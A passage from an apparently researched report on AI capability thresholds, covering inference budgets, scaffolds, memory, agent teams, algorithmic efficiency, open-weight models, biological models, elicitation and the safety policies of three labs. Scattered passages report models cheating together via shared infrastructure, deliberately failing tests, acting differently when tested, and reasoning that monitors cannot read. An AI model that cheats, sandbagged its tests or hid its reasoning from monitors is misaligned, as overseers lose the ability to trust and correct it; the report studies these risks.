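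Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget hides a model's ability on the tasks that would do the most damage. No model that AISI tested could complete The Last Ones, the simulated network attack described earlier, with a budget below 30 million tokens. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones, so comparing them at a small budget can make a large improvement look modest.

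Extra tokens eventually help less, even when the model can learn from its mistakes as it works. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares agents with themselves at budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, using Elo ratings, the chess system in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Independent attempts gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, because a group with ten times as many attempts is ten times as likely as the smaller group to contain the best attempt overall. Agents working in a single long session kept improving across the whole range, but past some point they gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase. Beyond that point, several shorter sessions make better use of the tokens, provided the user can tell which session did best.

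Nobody can learn the full effect of inference compute by inspecting a model before release, because users decide later how much to use. An outsider with early access can measure how performance rises with inference compute, as AISI did for Mythos Preview. On AISI's set of short cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, so AISI didn't find the limit.

### Can one number cover training and inference?

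If inference can substitute for training, it seems natural to count both. Ord offers a rule of thumb, in which an order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

If each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth 0.7 orders of magnitude of pre-training, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute should perform like one trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP. Ord concludes that this threatens the whole approach of selecting models by training compute. The 0.7 figure is rough, though. The studies he cites found that a tenfold increase in inference was often worth between about 3 and 10 times as much pre-training, which puts the equivalent training compute in this example anywhere from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP.

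The effect is also limited because, as Ord notes, many ways of using extra inference compute eventually stop helping. Someone who gave a model of GPT-4's level 100,000 times the usual compute might waste most of it. Researchers have to find better methods before a model can use that much compute well, though Ord thought they were doing so quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model without reaching a plateau.

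McFadyen and colleagues' results fit this account. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models leveled off early, while the newer ones generally kept improving. Ord's rule can't hold for tasks where the curve is already flat, such as HealthBench. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly concludes that extra inference can let smaller models beat larger ones on hard reasoning tasks, but that the gain depends on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers.

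Ellis-Mohr and colleagues make the case for treating training and inference as one budget. Leaving out some smaller terms, they write total compute as

total compute ≈ 6ND + 2NT

The first term is the earlier formula for training compute. In the second, T is the number of tokens the model processes in use over its lifetime. Each token takes only 2N operations because the parameters no longer change. For Llama 3.1 405B, inference would use more compute than training after about 47 trillion tokens. They argue that training and inference depend on each other, so anyone who looks only at training will misjudge the cost, energy use and performance of the whole system.

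This total is useful for planning a budget, but it is a poor measure of danger. A single cyberattack that used 50 million tokens would take Llama 3.1 405B about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would add only a millionth of its training compute to the total. Yet by Ord's rule, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens would help on that task about as much as multiplying training compute by eight. A popular chatbot could double its total by answering harmless questions. The amount of inference per task is more informative, but it depends on the user and can change from one hour to the next.

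Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that longer inference, scaffolds and compression together mean training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. That is true of individual models, but training compute still matters. The best performance post-training can achieve still rises with pre-training compute, and the newer models that gain most from long inference budgets may also have had more training.

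### Tools and scaffolds

A language model without tools can write a program but can't run it. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, tested how much direct access to a computer helps models in machine learning competitions, which resemble some of the work in AI research. In one setup, each model could only send back a complete program, which the researchers' software ran, returning any error messages. In another, the model could read files, run commands and fix its own mistakes. Models had six hours in both setups. Direct access to the computer improved results more than anything else the researchers tried.

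More elaborate scaffolds added little. Brilliantov and colleagues gave one agent a simple set of tools, told it to keep working for 24 hours, and compared it with four published scaffolds that direct the search for solutions in more detail, using the same hardware and time for each. With the strongest models, the simple agent matched or beat all four. One of the four seemed to do better than the simple agent with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, but the difference could have been due to chance.

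AISI has found signs that the advantage of good scaffolds over minimal ones on SWE-bench has been shrinking since late 2024. This may be because scaffolds matter less as models improve, because the benchmark has become too easy, or because people need time to build good scaffolds for new models.

Brilliantov and colleagues think that developers are now training models to do what scaffolds used to do for them. If so, outsiders will find it harder to tell where an ability comes from, because anyone can read the code of a published scaffold but companies rarely publish much about their post-training. Scaffolds still matter, since even the simple agent needed a computer, files and a way to run commands. A model that seems harmless in a chat window may be much less so once someone gives it those things. Davidson and colleagues point out that many people can afford to make such improvements after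 release, so a developer can't know all of them in advance.

### Persistent memory

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Persistent memory lets it keep information beyond that limit, or from one session to the next. There is much less evidence about memory than about reasoning or tools. The large gain in Davidson and colleagues' table came from looking up stored text, which is different from a model remembering its own work on a long project.

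In one of Brilliantov and colleagues' experiments, an agent made repeated attempts at each competition, starting each attempt with no information about the earlier ones. Other versions of the agent could build on their earlier code and notes. The best of these placed 2.7 percentile points higher among human competitors than the version without memory, but the 95% interval ran from 1.4 points worse to 6.6 points better, so memory might have made no difference. The versions also differed in how they chose which earlier solution to improve, and 24 hours may be too short for memory to matter much.

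Many tests already include a simple form of memory. When a run grew too long for the context window, McFadyen and colleagues had the model replace the earlier text with a summary. This allowed runs of many millions of tokens, but the researchers didn't test how the models would have done without the summaries.

Memory can add capability after a model has been tested, without changing its parameters. Testers usually start with a fresh copy of a model. After six months of work inside a company, the same model might have notes on the company's passwords, software and staff. A test before release could not have shown what it would be able to do with those notes.

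### Several agents working together

Brilliantov and colleagues also tested teams of agents on 14 of the competitions. The table gives the average percentage of human entries that each arrangement beat, using the solution the agents chose and then the one that turned out to be best:

| Arrangement | Solution the agents chose | Best solution in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 | 69.3 |
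| One agent that can delegate to others | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Three agents working separately | 67.8 | 71.8 |
| Three agents that can send one another messages | 58.9 | 68.6 |

Three separate agents produced better solutions than one, but much of the advantage disappeared when they had to choose which to submit, another example of the difficulty of checking answers. Letting the three communicate seemed to make their results worse. They won a medal in 33.3% of competitions, compared with 55.7% for a single agent, though having to share one machine may have held them back. Most of the other differences were small enough to be due to chance.

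These results may not hold for long. Epoch AI observes that many teams of agents rely on elaborate prompts, and expects developers to start training agents to work together. Any user can write a prompt that sets up a team, so a developer can try the obvious arrangements before release. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn that a company had trained its models to cooperate. A team can also form without anyone designing it, as when the OpenAI models described earlier used shared infrastructure to coordinate their cheating.

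### Reasoning that people can't read

A design can make a model more dangerous without making it more capable if it makes it harder to find out what the model is doing. Most reasoning models write out their reasoning as text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers can read this text for signs that a model is cheating, planning an attack or deliberately failing a test. AISI's search for models that hid their abilities relied partly on this text. Monitorability is how well people or automated monitors can detect such behavior from what they can observe.

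At each step, a language model calculates thousands of numbers, uses them to choose a single token, and adds that token to the text. Choosing one token from 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits of information, far less than the numbers contain. A developer could instead feed the numbers themselves back into the model, so that it carries more of its work from one step to the next. The model might then reason better or with less computation, but a person trying to monitor its reasoning would see only long lists of numbers. Reasoning written in words can also become harder to monitor if the model uses abbreviations that nobody else understands or leaves out the considerations that decided its answer.

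In September 2026, OpenAI reported lower monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. This finding concerns how well people can oversee the model and is separate from its results on tests such as Zero Energy.

Only some of the designs that add capability make a model harder to understand. An agent that runs commands leaves a record of them, and memory kept as written notes can be easier to inspect than memory stored as numbers. Longer reasoning in plain language gives a monitor more to read, although it may be too much for a person to read in full. Training compute doesn't measure these differences. Two models could use the same amount and score the same on every test, even if one reasons in English and the other in numbers.

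The second model needs closer examination for two reasons. First, its test results are less trustworthy, because testers have one fewer way to tell whether a low score reflects inability or deliberate failure. Second, the developer has lost a safeguard. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's reasoning catches 90 of every 100 attempts to misuse the model, and a new design reduces this to 50. The number of attempts that get through rises from 10 to 50, although the model is no more capable. Under the method that Koessler and colleagues recommend, a company sets its capability thresholds on the assumption that particular safeguards work. When one of those safeguards weakens, the company should lower its thresholds.

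Monitoring a model's readable reasoning is still useful if it catches some misuse, even though that reasoning was never fully reliable. A model can write a harmless explanation and act for other reasons, so a monitor that relies on the text may miss the danger. This is a reason to add other checks, such as watching what the model does.

An opaque design matters much less when a system can do little harm. AlphaGo Zero could play at a professional level without any explicit reasoning, and nobody needed to inspect how it chose its moves because it could only play Go. Extra scrutiny is most justified for general models that can already act on computers or give expert advice, even if they fall short of a capability threshold. Outsiders would usually learn that a model has an opaque design only if the developer told them, because companies can keep the architecture secret and show users only a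 summary of the reasoning.

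## How small can a dangerous model be?

A model can be dangerous even if its developer used far less compute than the largest companies do. One reason is that an ability that first takes an enormous training run to produce in a general model may later take only a moderate one, as training comes to need less compute. The other is that a specialized model, such as one that handles only proteins or DNA, needs much less compute than one that also has to write essays and computer programs.

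### Falling compute requirements

Over time, better architectures, training methods and data reduce the training compute needed for a given level of performance. This reduction is called algorithmic efficiency. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that training GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match GPT-3's performance for a tenth of the price, though cheaper computing may explain part of the saving.

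*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given score on two standard collections of text halved about every 8 months, or fell nearly threefold each year. The estimate used more than 200 test results covering 2012 to 2023. Its 95% interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to a yearly fall of 1.8 to 5.3 times. *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a similar range of roughly 2 to 6 times a year.

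Several other estimates are close to this. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites a guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and researchers' estimate of about 3 times a year, based on the falling price of using open models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of ability, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

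*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, reports a much higher figure, based on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, the researcher drew a line through the models that had set a new record for reaching it with the least compute. The median line implies a gain of 16 times a year, and an average weighted by the researcher's own judgment is about 60. The researcher forecast a gain of about 20 times for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

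The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues measured how efficiently pre-training teaches a model to predict text. The MIRI analysis uses the test scores of finished models, so it also includes gains from post-training. Some of those scores may reflect longer reasoning when the model is used, or training on material that resembles the tests, more than they reflect more efficient training. Catching up may also be easier than leading, because a developer who comes second knows that the goal is reachable and can learn from what the leader has published.

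Estimates of how fast efficiency improves also depend on which model they start from. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though it calls this figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released six and a half months later, scored slightly higher on Epoch's index (148.2 against 147.4) with an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 86 times less. If that difference were all due to progress over time, efficiency would be improving by a factor of roughly 3,000 a year. But only 16 days after Grok 4, Alibaba released a Qwen3 model that used even less compute than Kimi K2.5 and scored 145.8, well within the margin of error. Most of the difference in compute was therefore due to differences between developers, and very little to progress over time.

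In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. It also suggests that most of the progress may have come from better data.

The rate of algorithmic progress may also differ with model size. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate amounts to a 22,000-fold gain over ten years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) calculates that the gain could be as low as 20-fold for a training run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. At 2023 levels of compute, replacing an older architecture, the LSTM, with the transformer accounted for 72% of the gain, measured on a logarithmic scale. A run of 10¹⁶ FLOP is far too small to produce a useful chatbot, so the 20-fold figure doesn't describe the models at issue here, but it is a reason to be careful about applying a rate measured on large models to small ones.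 Progress that depends on a few big changes also won't arrive evenly each year.

Even the lower estimates have large consequences for a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of g each year, the time until it drops from C₀ to C₁ is

t = ln(C₀ / C₁) / ln g

Suppose that an ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10²⁵ FLOP is enough | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough |
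|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 |

After that time, a developer could train a model with the same ability and stay below the 10²⁵ threshold in European Union law. The calculation assumes that the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls at the same rate as the compute needed for general performance, which nobody has established. For example, a new technique that improved a model's writing but not its hacking wouldn't reduce the compute needed for hacking.

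The dollar cost of training falls faster than the amount of compute required. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation every year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this cuts the cost of training by a factor of about 3.9 a year, so a tenfold drop takes about 1.7 years.

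### Learning from a larger model

A developer can also save compute through distillation, in which a small model (the student) trains on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). The developer sends the teacher many questions, keeps the good answers and trains the student to reproduce them. The teacher can write out every step of the reasoning behind an answer, which text from the internet often leaves out. If the developer has access to the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, the student can also train on those, which gives it more information than the selected token alone.

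Training a small model on a larger model's answers takes very little computation. Suppose that Llama 3.1 405B writes a billion tokens of worked answers, and a pre-trained model with 8 billion parameters trains on them once. By the formulas given earlier, writing the answers takes 2 × 405 billion × 1 billion, or about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training the student on them takes 6 × 8 billion × 1 billion, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Together they take about 1/44,000 of the compute that Meta used to train the teacher. A count of the student's own training compute would leave out everything Meta used.

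Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can't transfer abilities that those answers don't show. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports on joint tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). One test used 41 real vulnerabilities in a component of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 did better than China's GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, and The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible explanation. If a closed model refuses to write attack code, a developer who trains on its answers will have few examples of attack code to use. This explanation is only conjecture, and Kimi K3 could have fallen behind for other reasons.

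### Why the largest developers usually get there first

Better algorithms help large developers as well as small ones. Pilz and colleagues describe an access effect, in which a given level of performance costs less and so more people can afford it, and a performance effect, in which a given budget buys better performance. In their example, a large company, a smaller company and an individual each have a fixed budget. The large company reaches a new ability first, followed by the smaller company and eventually the individual. By then the large company has abilities that neither of the others can reach.

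In reality, the large company's budget grows too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold each year, a frontier company's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, while that of a developer who keeps using the same chips for the same length of time grows threefold. Leading companies may also keep their best algorithms secret. The gap between the leader and everyone else can therefore grow even as everyone else gains abilities they used to lack.

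This argument supports using training compute as a first filter, at least for general models. If dangerous abilities nearly always appear first in the largest training runs, governments can watch a handful of companies and get some warning before the abilities spread. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the time before they spread to prepare defenses, for example by having the most advanced models find and fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

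The warning is only useful if the leading developer notices the ability before release. A better model also doesn't always provide a good defense. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still can't find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. And a model that can break into a hospital's network keeps that ability after a better model appears, though the hospital might have better protection by then if it can afford it and installs it in time.

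### The lead over open-weight models

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, nobody else has to pay to train it. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take it back. The time open-weight models take to match closed ones is therefore a rough measure of how long defenders have to prepare.

Epoch AI calculated this lag for every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, by finding the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model had to have a higher estimated score. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that by December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.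 Raschka used a different index, so the two results don't show that the lag shrank.

Both figures may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI notes that these models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Companies also sometimes don't release their most capable models, so the true frontier may be further ahead.

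On cyber tasks, leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

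A short lag can still leave a large difference in ability if closed models have just improved quickly. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made large gains in April, and AISI said GLM-5.2's results couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat them. CAISI also found GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models" on cyber tasks. In October, Barry (2026) reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the newer GLM-5.3 had the highest cyber score of any open-weight model.

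Some open-weight models have around a trillion parameters and need expensive hardware to run, but several of the best took only moderate amounts of compute to train. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 each used between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, all below 10²⁵. Kimi K2.5 scored within 2 points of GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year.

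The same page describes an October 2026 experiment on real software. Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model turned fixes for six releases into working attacks, for about $1,000 each. This is much stronger evidence of practical ability than a score on a simulated network, although the researchers had no intention of attacking anyone.

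It is much less clear how much harm criminals have done with open-weight models. A company that runs a closed model can search its records for misuse, but nobody can monitor copies of open-weight models on private computers. The absence of a reported catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that people aren't misusing them.

### Specialized models of biology

Proteins are chains of amino acids and DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical bases, so biologists can write both as strings of letters. Developers train biological sequence models to fill in missing letters or predict the next one, much as they train language models on text. To do this well, a model must learn patterns that evolution has left in the sequences. Scientists can then use it to predict how a protein will behave or to propose new proteins for medicines.

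Some of the most useful biological models took very little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, took 10²⁰ FLOP, about 3,000 times less than GPT-3 and 100,000 times less than the European threshold. AlphaFold is an ordinary research tool, so its size doesn't prove that a dangerous model could be equally small. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general models, but they warn that specialized models of how viruses interact with their hosts could significantly help weapons development without needing much compute.

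For this reason, US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set a lower reporting threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Companies had to report on these models if training used more than 10²³ operations, compared with 10²⁶ for other models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The lower threshold for biological models would have covered some models that a general one misses. Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion bases. The formula 6ND puts its training compute at about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 22 times the order's biological threshold but less than a quarter of the European one. AlphaFold would still have fallen below the biological threshold by a factor of a thousand.

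Compute is also a poor measure of danger among biological models, since a large model of plant genomes may be less worrying than a small model of human viruses. The rule also covered only models trained "primarily" on biological data, so a general model could learn from more biological data than any specialized one and still fall outside the rule if most of its training data was ordinary text.

The US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) that existing tools of this kind could help design individual molecules, including toxins, but that none could design a new virus from scratch. A lack of suitable training data was one of the main obstacles. Later that year, experts used genome models to design the working bacterial viruses mentioned earlier, which makes the Academies' conclusion less reassuring. However, they started from a well-known virus with a very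 small genome and had to test many designs in a laboratory to find the ones that worked.

If data is the main obstacle, controlling data may work better than counting operations. The Arc Institute left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of Evo 2's training data. The National Academies recommended that the US government keep track of new datasets that could make more dangerous designs possible. Data controls wouldn't go out of date as training became more efficient, and they could cover a few sensitive kinds of data without restricting most biological research. But much sequence data is already public, and once a developer releases a model's parameters, others can train it further on the data the developer left out. Scientists developing vaccines may also need the restricted data.

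No publicly known attack has involved a biological design model. That is only weak evidence of safety, because few people attempt such attacks and the tools are new. Tests of these models mostly measure how well they predict or design sequences, not how much they help someone who still has to make something in a laboratory. To measure that help, researchers would need a trial like the laboratory one described earlier for language models, built around a harmless task. They would have to include experienced biologists as well as novices, because these tools take expertise to use and may help experts the most.

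## How do developers test whether a model has crossed a threshold?

A capability threshold describes what people could do with a model in the real world, such as make a biological weapon. Testing that directly would mean helping someone make the weapon, so developers instead give the model safer tasks and judge from the results how close it is to the threshold. The full procedure is to describe a path to harm, choose tasks that represent its hard steps, get the model's best performance on them, compare the result with a level set in advance, and leave a margin for later improvement.

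### Turning a path to harm into a test

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) starts from the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm. For each one, the company sets the threshold at the smallest set of abilities a model would need. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists stages for a new biological or chemical weapon, from designing the agent and checking that it works to preparing it for use and spreading it.

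Testers then look for the steps that stop people today. If a novice can already do four of an attack's six steps with a search engine, a model that does well on those four adds little danger, so the test should concentrate on the other two. When a step is too dangerous to try, testers use a substitute, such as growing a harmless virus that requires the same laboratory skills.

The right difficulty for a stand-in task depends on what the testers want to conclude. They need a task no harder than the real one to rule an ability out, because a model that can't break into an undefended network is unlikely to break into a defended one. Showing that a model has the ability requires a task at least as hard as the real one. AISI's simulated company networks had no defenders, so a model's failure on them was stronger evidence about its ability to carry out real attacks than a success.

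Fixing the passing score in advance makes it harder for a company with a finished model and a launch date to decide afterward that a worrying score is acceptable. But in October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance. It says such tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. It now requires an argument, based on all the evidence, about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic still publishes a description of the threshold before testing, but not the score that would count as crossing it, so outsiders can't easily check whether the company has changed its standard.

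### What a failed test rules out

A model may fail a test just because testers gave it poor instructions, too few tokens or the wrong tools. Trying to avoid such mistakes is called elicitation. The better the elicitation, the stronger the evidence from a failed test that the model lacks the capability.

Suppose testers think there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out a certain attack. If it can, their test reveals this with probability e, and if it can't, it always fails. When the model fails, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

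(1 − e) / (2 − e)

If elicitation is excellent and e is 95%, the chance falls from 50% to about 5%. If e is 50%, it falls only to 33%. If e is 20%, it falls only to 44%, so the testers have learned very little.

Developers' tests don't always bring out everything a model can do. In an October 2024 entry in its public log of policy changes, Anthropic acknowledged that some earlier tests had left out basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step and taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). It thought there was little risk that it had seriously underestimated its models.

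Its original policy had mentioned spending 1% of compute on elicitation. For a model like Llama 3.1 405B, that would be 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3. The company replaced this figure with a more general requirement to match the effort that a likely attacker would make, which is closer to what matters but harder to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers and finds that only 7 include provisions on elicitation and 9 include provisions on how often to test.

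Google DeepMind acknowledges that outsiders may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than the company does in its tests. It therefore tries to test models with suitable scaffolds and plenty of inference compute. It considers AI research an exception, because it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort than Google into speeding up that research. It can also check whether models are already speeding up its own AI work.

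Safeguards can hide a model's capabilities during testing. A model that refuses to write attack code will score badly on a hacking test even if it could write the code, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

### Leaving a margin

Even a well-run test shows only what a model could do that day with the tools available then, so developers try to act before a model reaches a threshold. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" below its main ones to flag any model that might cross a main threshold before its next full assessment. If progress speeds up, the company may test more often or move the alert thresholds. It may also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if its experts decide that the model is still far from the main threshold. That makes sense when the alert threshold was too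 sensitive, but a company could also do it to postpone a difficult decision each time a model improves.

Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold buffer. A model would count as safely below a threshold only if a model with about six times its effective compute would also be below it. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. At the fifteenfold yearly growth estimated earlier for a leading company, effective compute grows sixfold in about eight months, so the buffer would be enough for a company that tests every six months.

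But improvements don't arrive at a steady rate. Epoch AI estimated that training a model to reason improves it about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, which would exceed the sixfold buffer by itself.

Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer, because it could not reliably predict what a model with six times the scale could do. It relied on rough predictions instead and considered the danger small, since abilities had been improving fairly smoothly. It then dropped the number from its policy. Forecasts from smaller models can be badly wrong, so the old figure was probably more precise than anyone could justify. But without a number, the size of the margin depends on the company's judgment.

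Developers of open-weight models need a larger margin, because they can't add safeguards or withdraw the model if someone later invents a better scaffold.

### The thresholds at three companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written policy that they revise often. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is dated April 2025. Constantin reported in August 2026, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, but the company was still using the April 2025 version's levels in November. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and is the ninth version since 2023. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its policy on April 17, 2026.

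OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two capability levels. A High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and a Critical one could create unprecedented new ways. Google DeepMind calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels, but these are closer to a single warning line than to OpenAI's Critical level. Anthropic calls its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2.

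| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High and Critical levels | CB-1: significantly helping people with basic technical training to make or obtain known weapons and use them. CB-2: replacing the rare experts needed to develop new ones | Helping people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattacks | Critical: exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a broad goal | No threshold | Helping with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
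| AI research | High and Critical levels, with High defined by the effect on OpenAI's researchers | Replacing all the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or doubling the pace of AI progress | Substantially speeding up AI progress, or doing all the work of any Google team that improves AI at a similar cost |

These definitions vary in precision. Anthropic specifies that CB-2 concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. The model's users would be a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities but lacks expertise that only a few hundred people in the world have. Google DeepMind's phrase "severe scale" leaves much more to the company's judgment.

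Test results also depend on the baseline used to measure how much a model helps. Google DeepMind compares the model's help with what people could do without generative AI, while the baseline for Anthropic's CB-2 threshold is a world with only the best models of 2023. If a company instead compared each model with the one before it, a series of small improvements could add up to a very dangerous ability without any model crossing the threshold. But both companies consider what rival models already offer when they decide how to respond. A company could therefore find that its model had crossed a threshold and still release it, partly because a similar model was already public.

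Thresholds for AI research are especially hard to write. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which compute and algorithms each improve threefold, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace would mean two such years in one, an 81-fold gain. The July 2026 version clarifies that if AI tools speed up research but other things slow it down, so that overall progress stays steady, the company won't count this as doubling the pace. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives little reason to expect a sudden acceleration. But the model could be doing a large share of the research without crossing that part of the threshold, and progress could speed up quickly if the other obstacles disappeared.

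Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI handles persuasion outside its framework, while Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also have thresholds for models that might act against their operators. A model meets Anthropic's threshold if it could plausibly carry out sabotage in an important setting, such as Anthropic's own training of later models. Google DeepMind's is a lower, "tracked" level, which a model reaches if it has enough stealth and awareness of its situation that the company can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control.

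The companies also differ in what prompts an assessment. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it. After later rounds of post-training, it checks for large improvements and repeats the full assessment if they could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also analyzes any newly released model that is significantly more capable than those it has already covered. If it decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research, it has 30 days to analyze that model.

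Anthropic once required new tests whenever effective compute grew fourfold, but its current policy has no such trigger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, explains that the *Preparedness Framework* doesn't depend on the amounts of compute specified in law. These companies can look directly at what their models do, so they have less need than a government does to use compute as a proxy for capability.

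At OpenAI, a model that reaches the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity needs tighter security and, before outside release, safeguards against misuse. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards during development. The outside analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the 2025 version didn't yet specify the response to Critical, so it gave OpenAI little guidance for the first model to reach that threshold.

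For a CB-1 model, Anthropic promises to maintain protections that include automated filters, vetting of users who want exemptions, and measures against theft of the parameters. For CB-2, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover more kinds of use. It recommends considerably more for the whole industry, including security that would make well-funded attackers unlikely to steal the parameters, but it doesn't promise to do this alone.

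GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. If a model can automate AI research, the company now promises to delay it only in certain cases, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. It argues that if careful developers stop alone, the least careful ones will set the pace. That may be true, but under the new policy, a finding that a model has crossed a threshold no longer automatically leads to a pause.

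When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's misuse thresholds, the company can release it externally only after judging the remaining risk acceptable and supporting that judgment with a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. It doesn't require this for internal use. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, considers the 2026 version of the framework an improvement but objects that it still relies on internal judgment with little outside accountability.

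OpenAI has also proposed industry-wide thresholds. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one, according to the Ukrainian news agency РБК-Україна in *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score calculated from a model's loss. Perplexity would be easy to measure, but it doesn't show which dangerous tasks a model can do, and companies would have to use the same text to get comparable scores.

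### How OpenAI reached its decision on Astra

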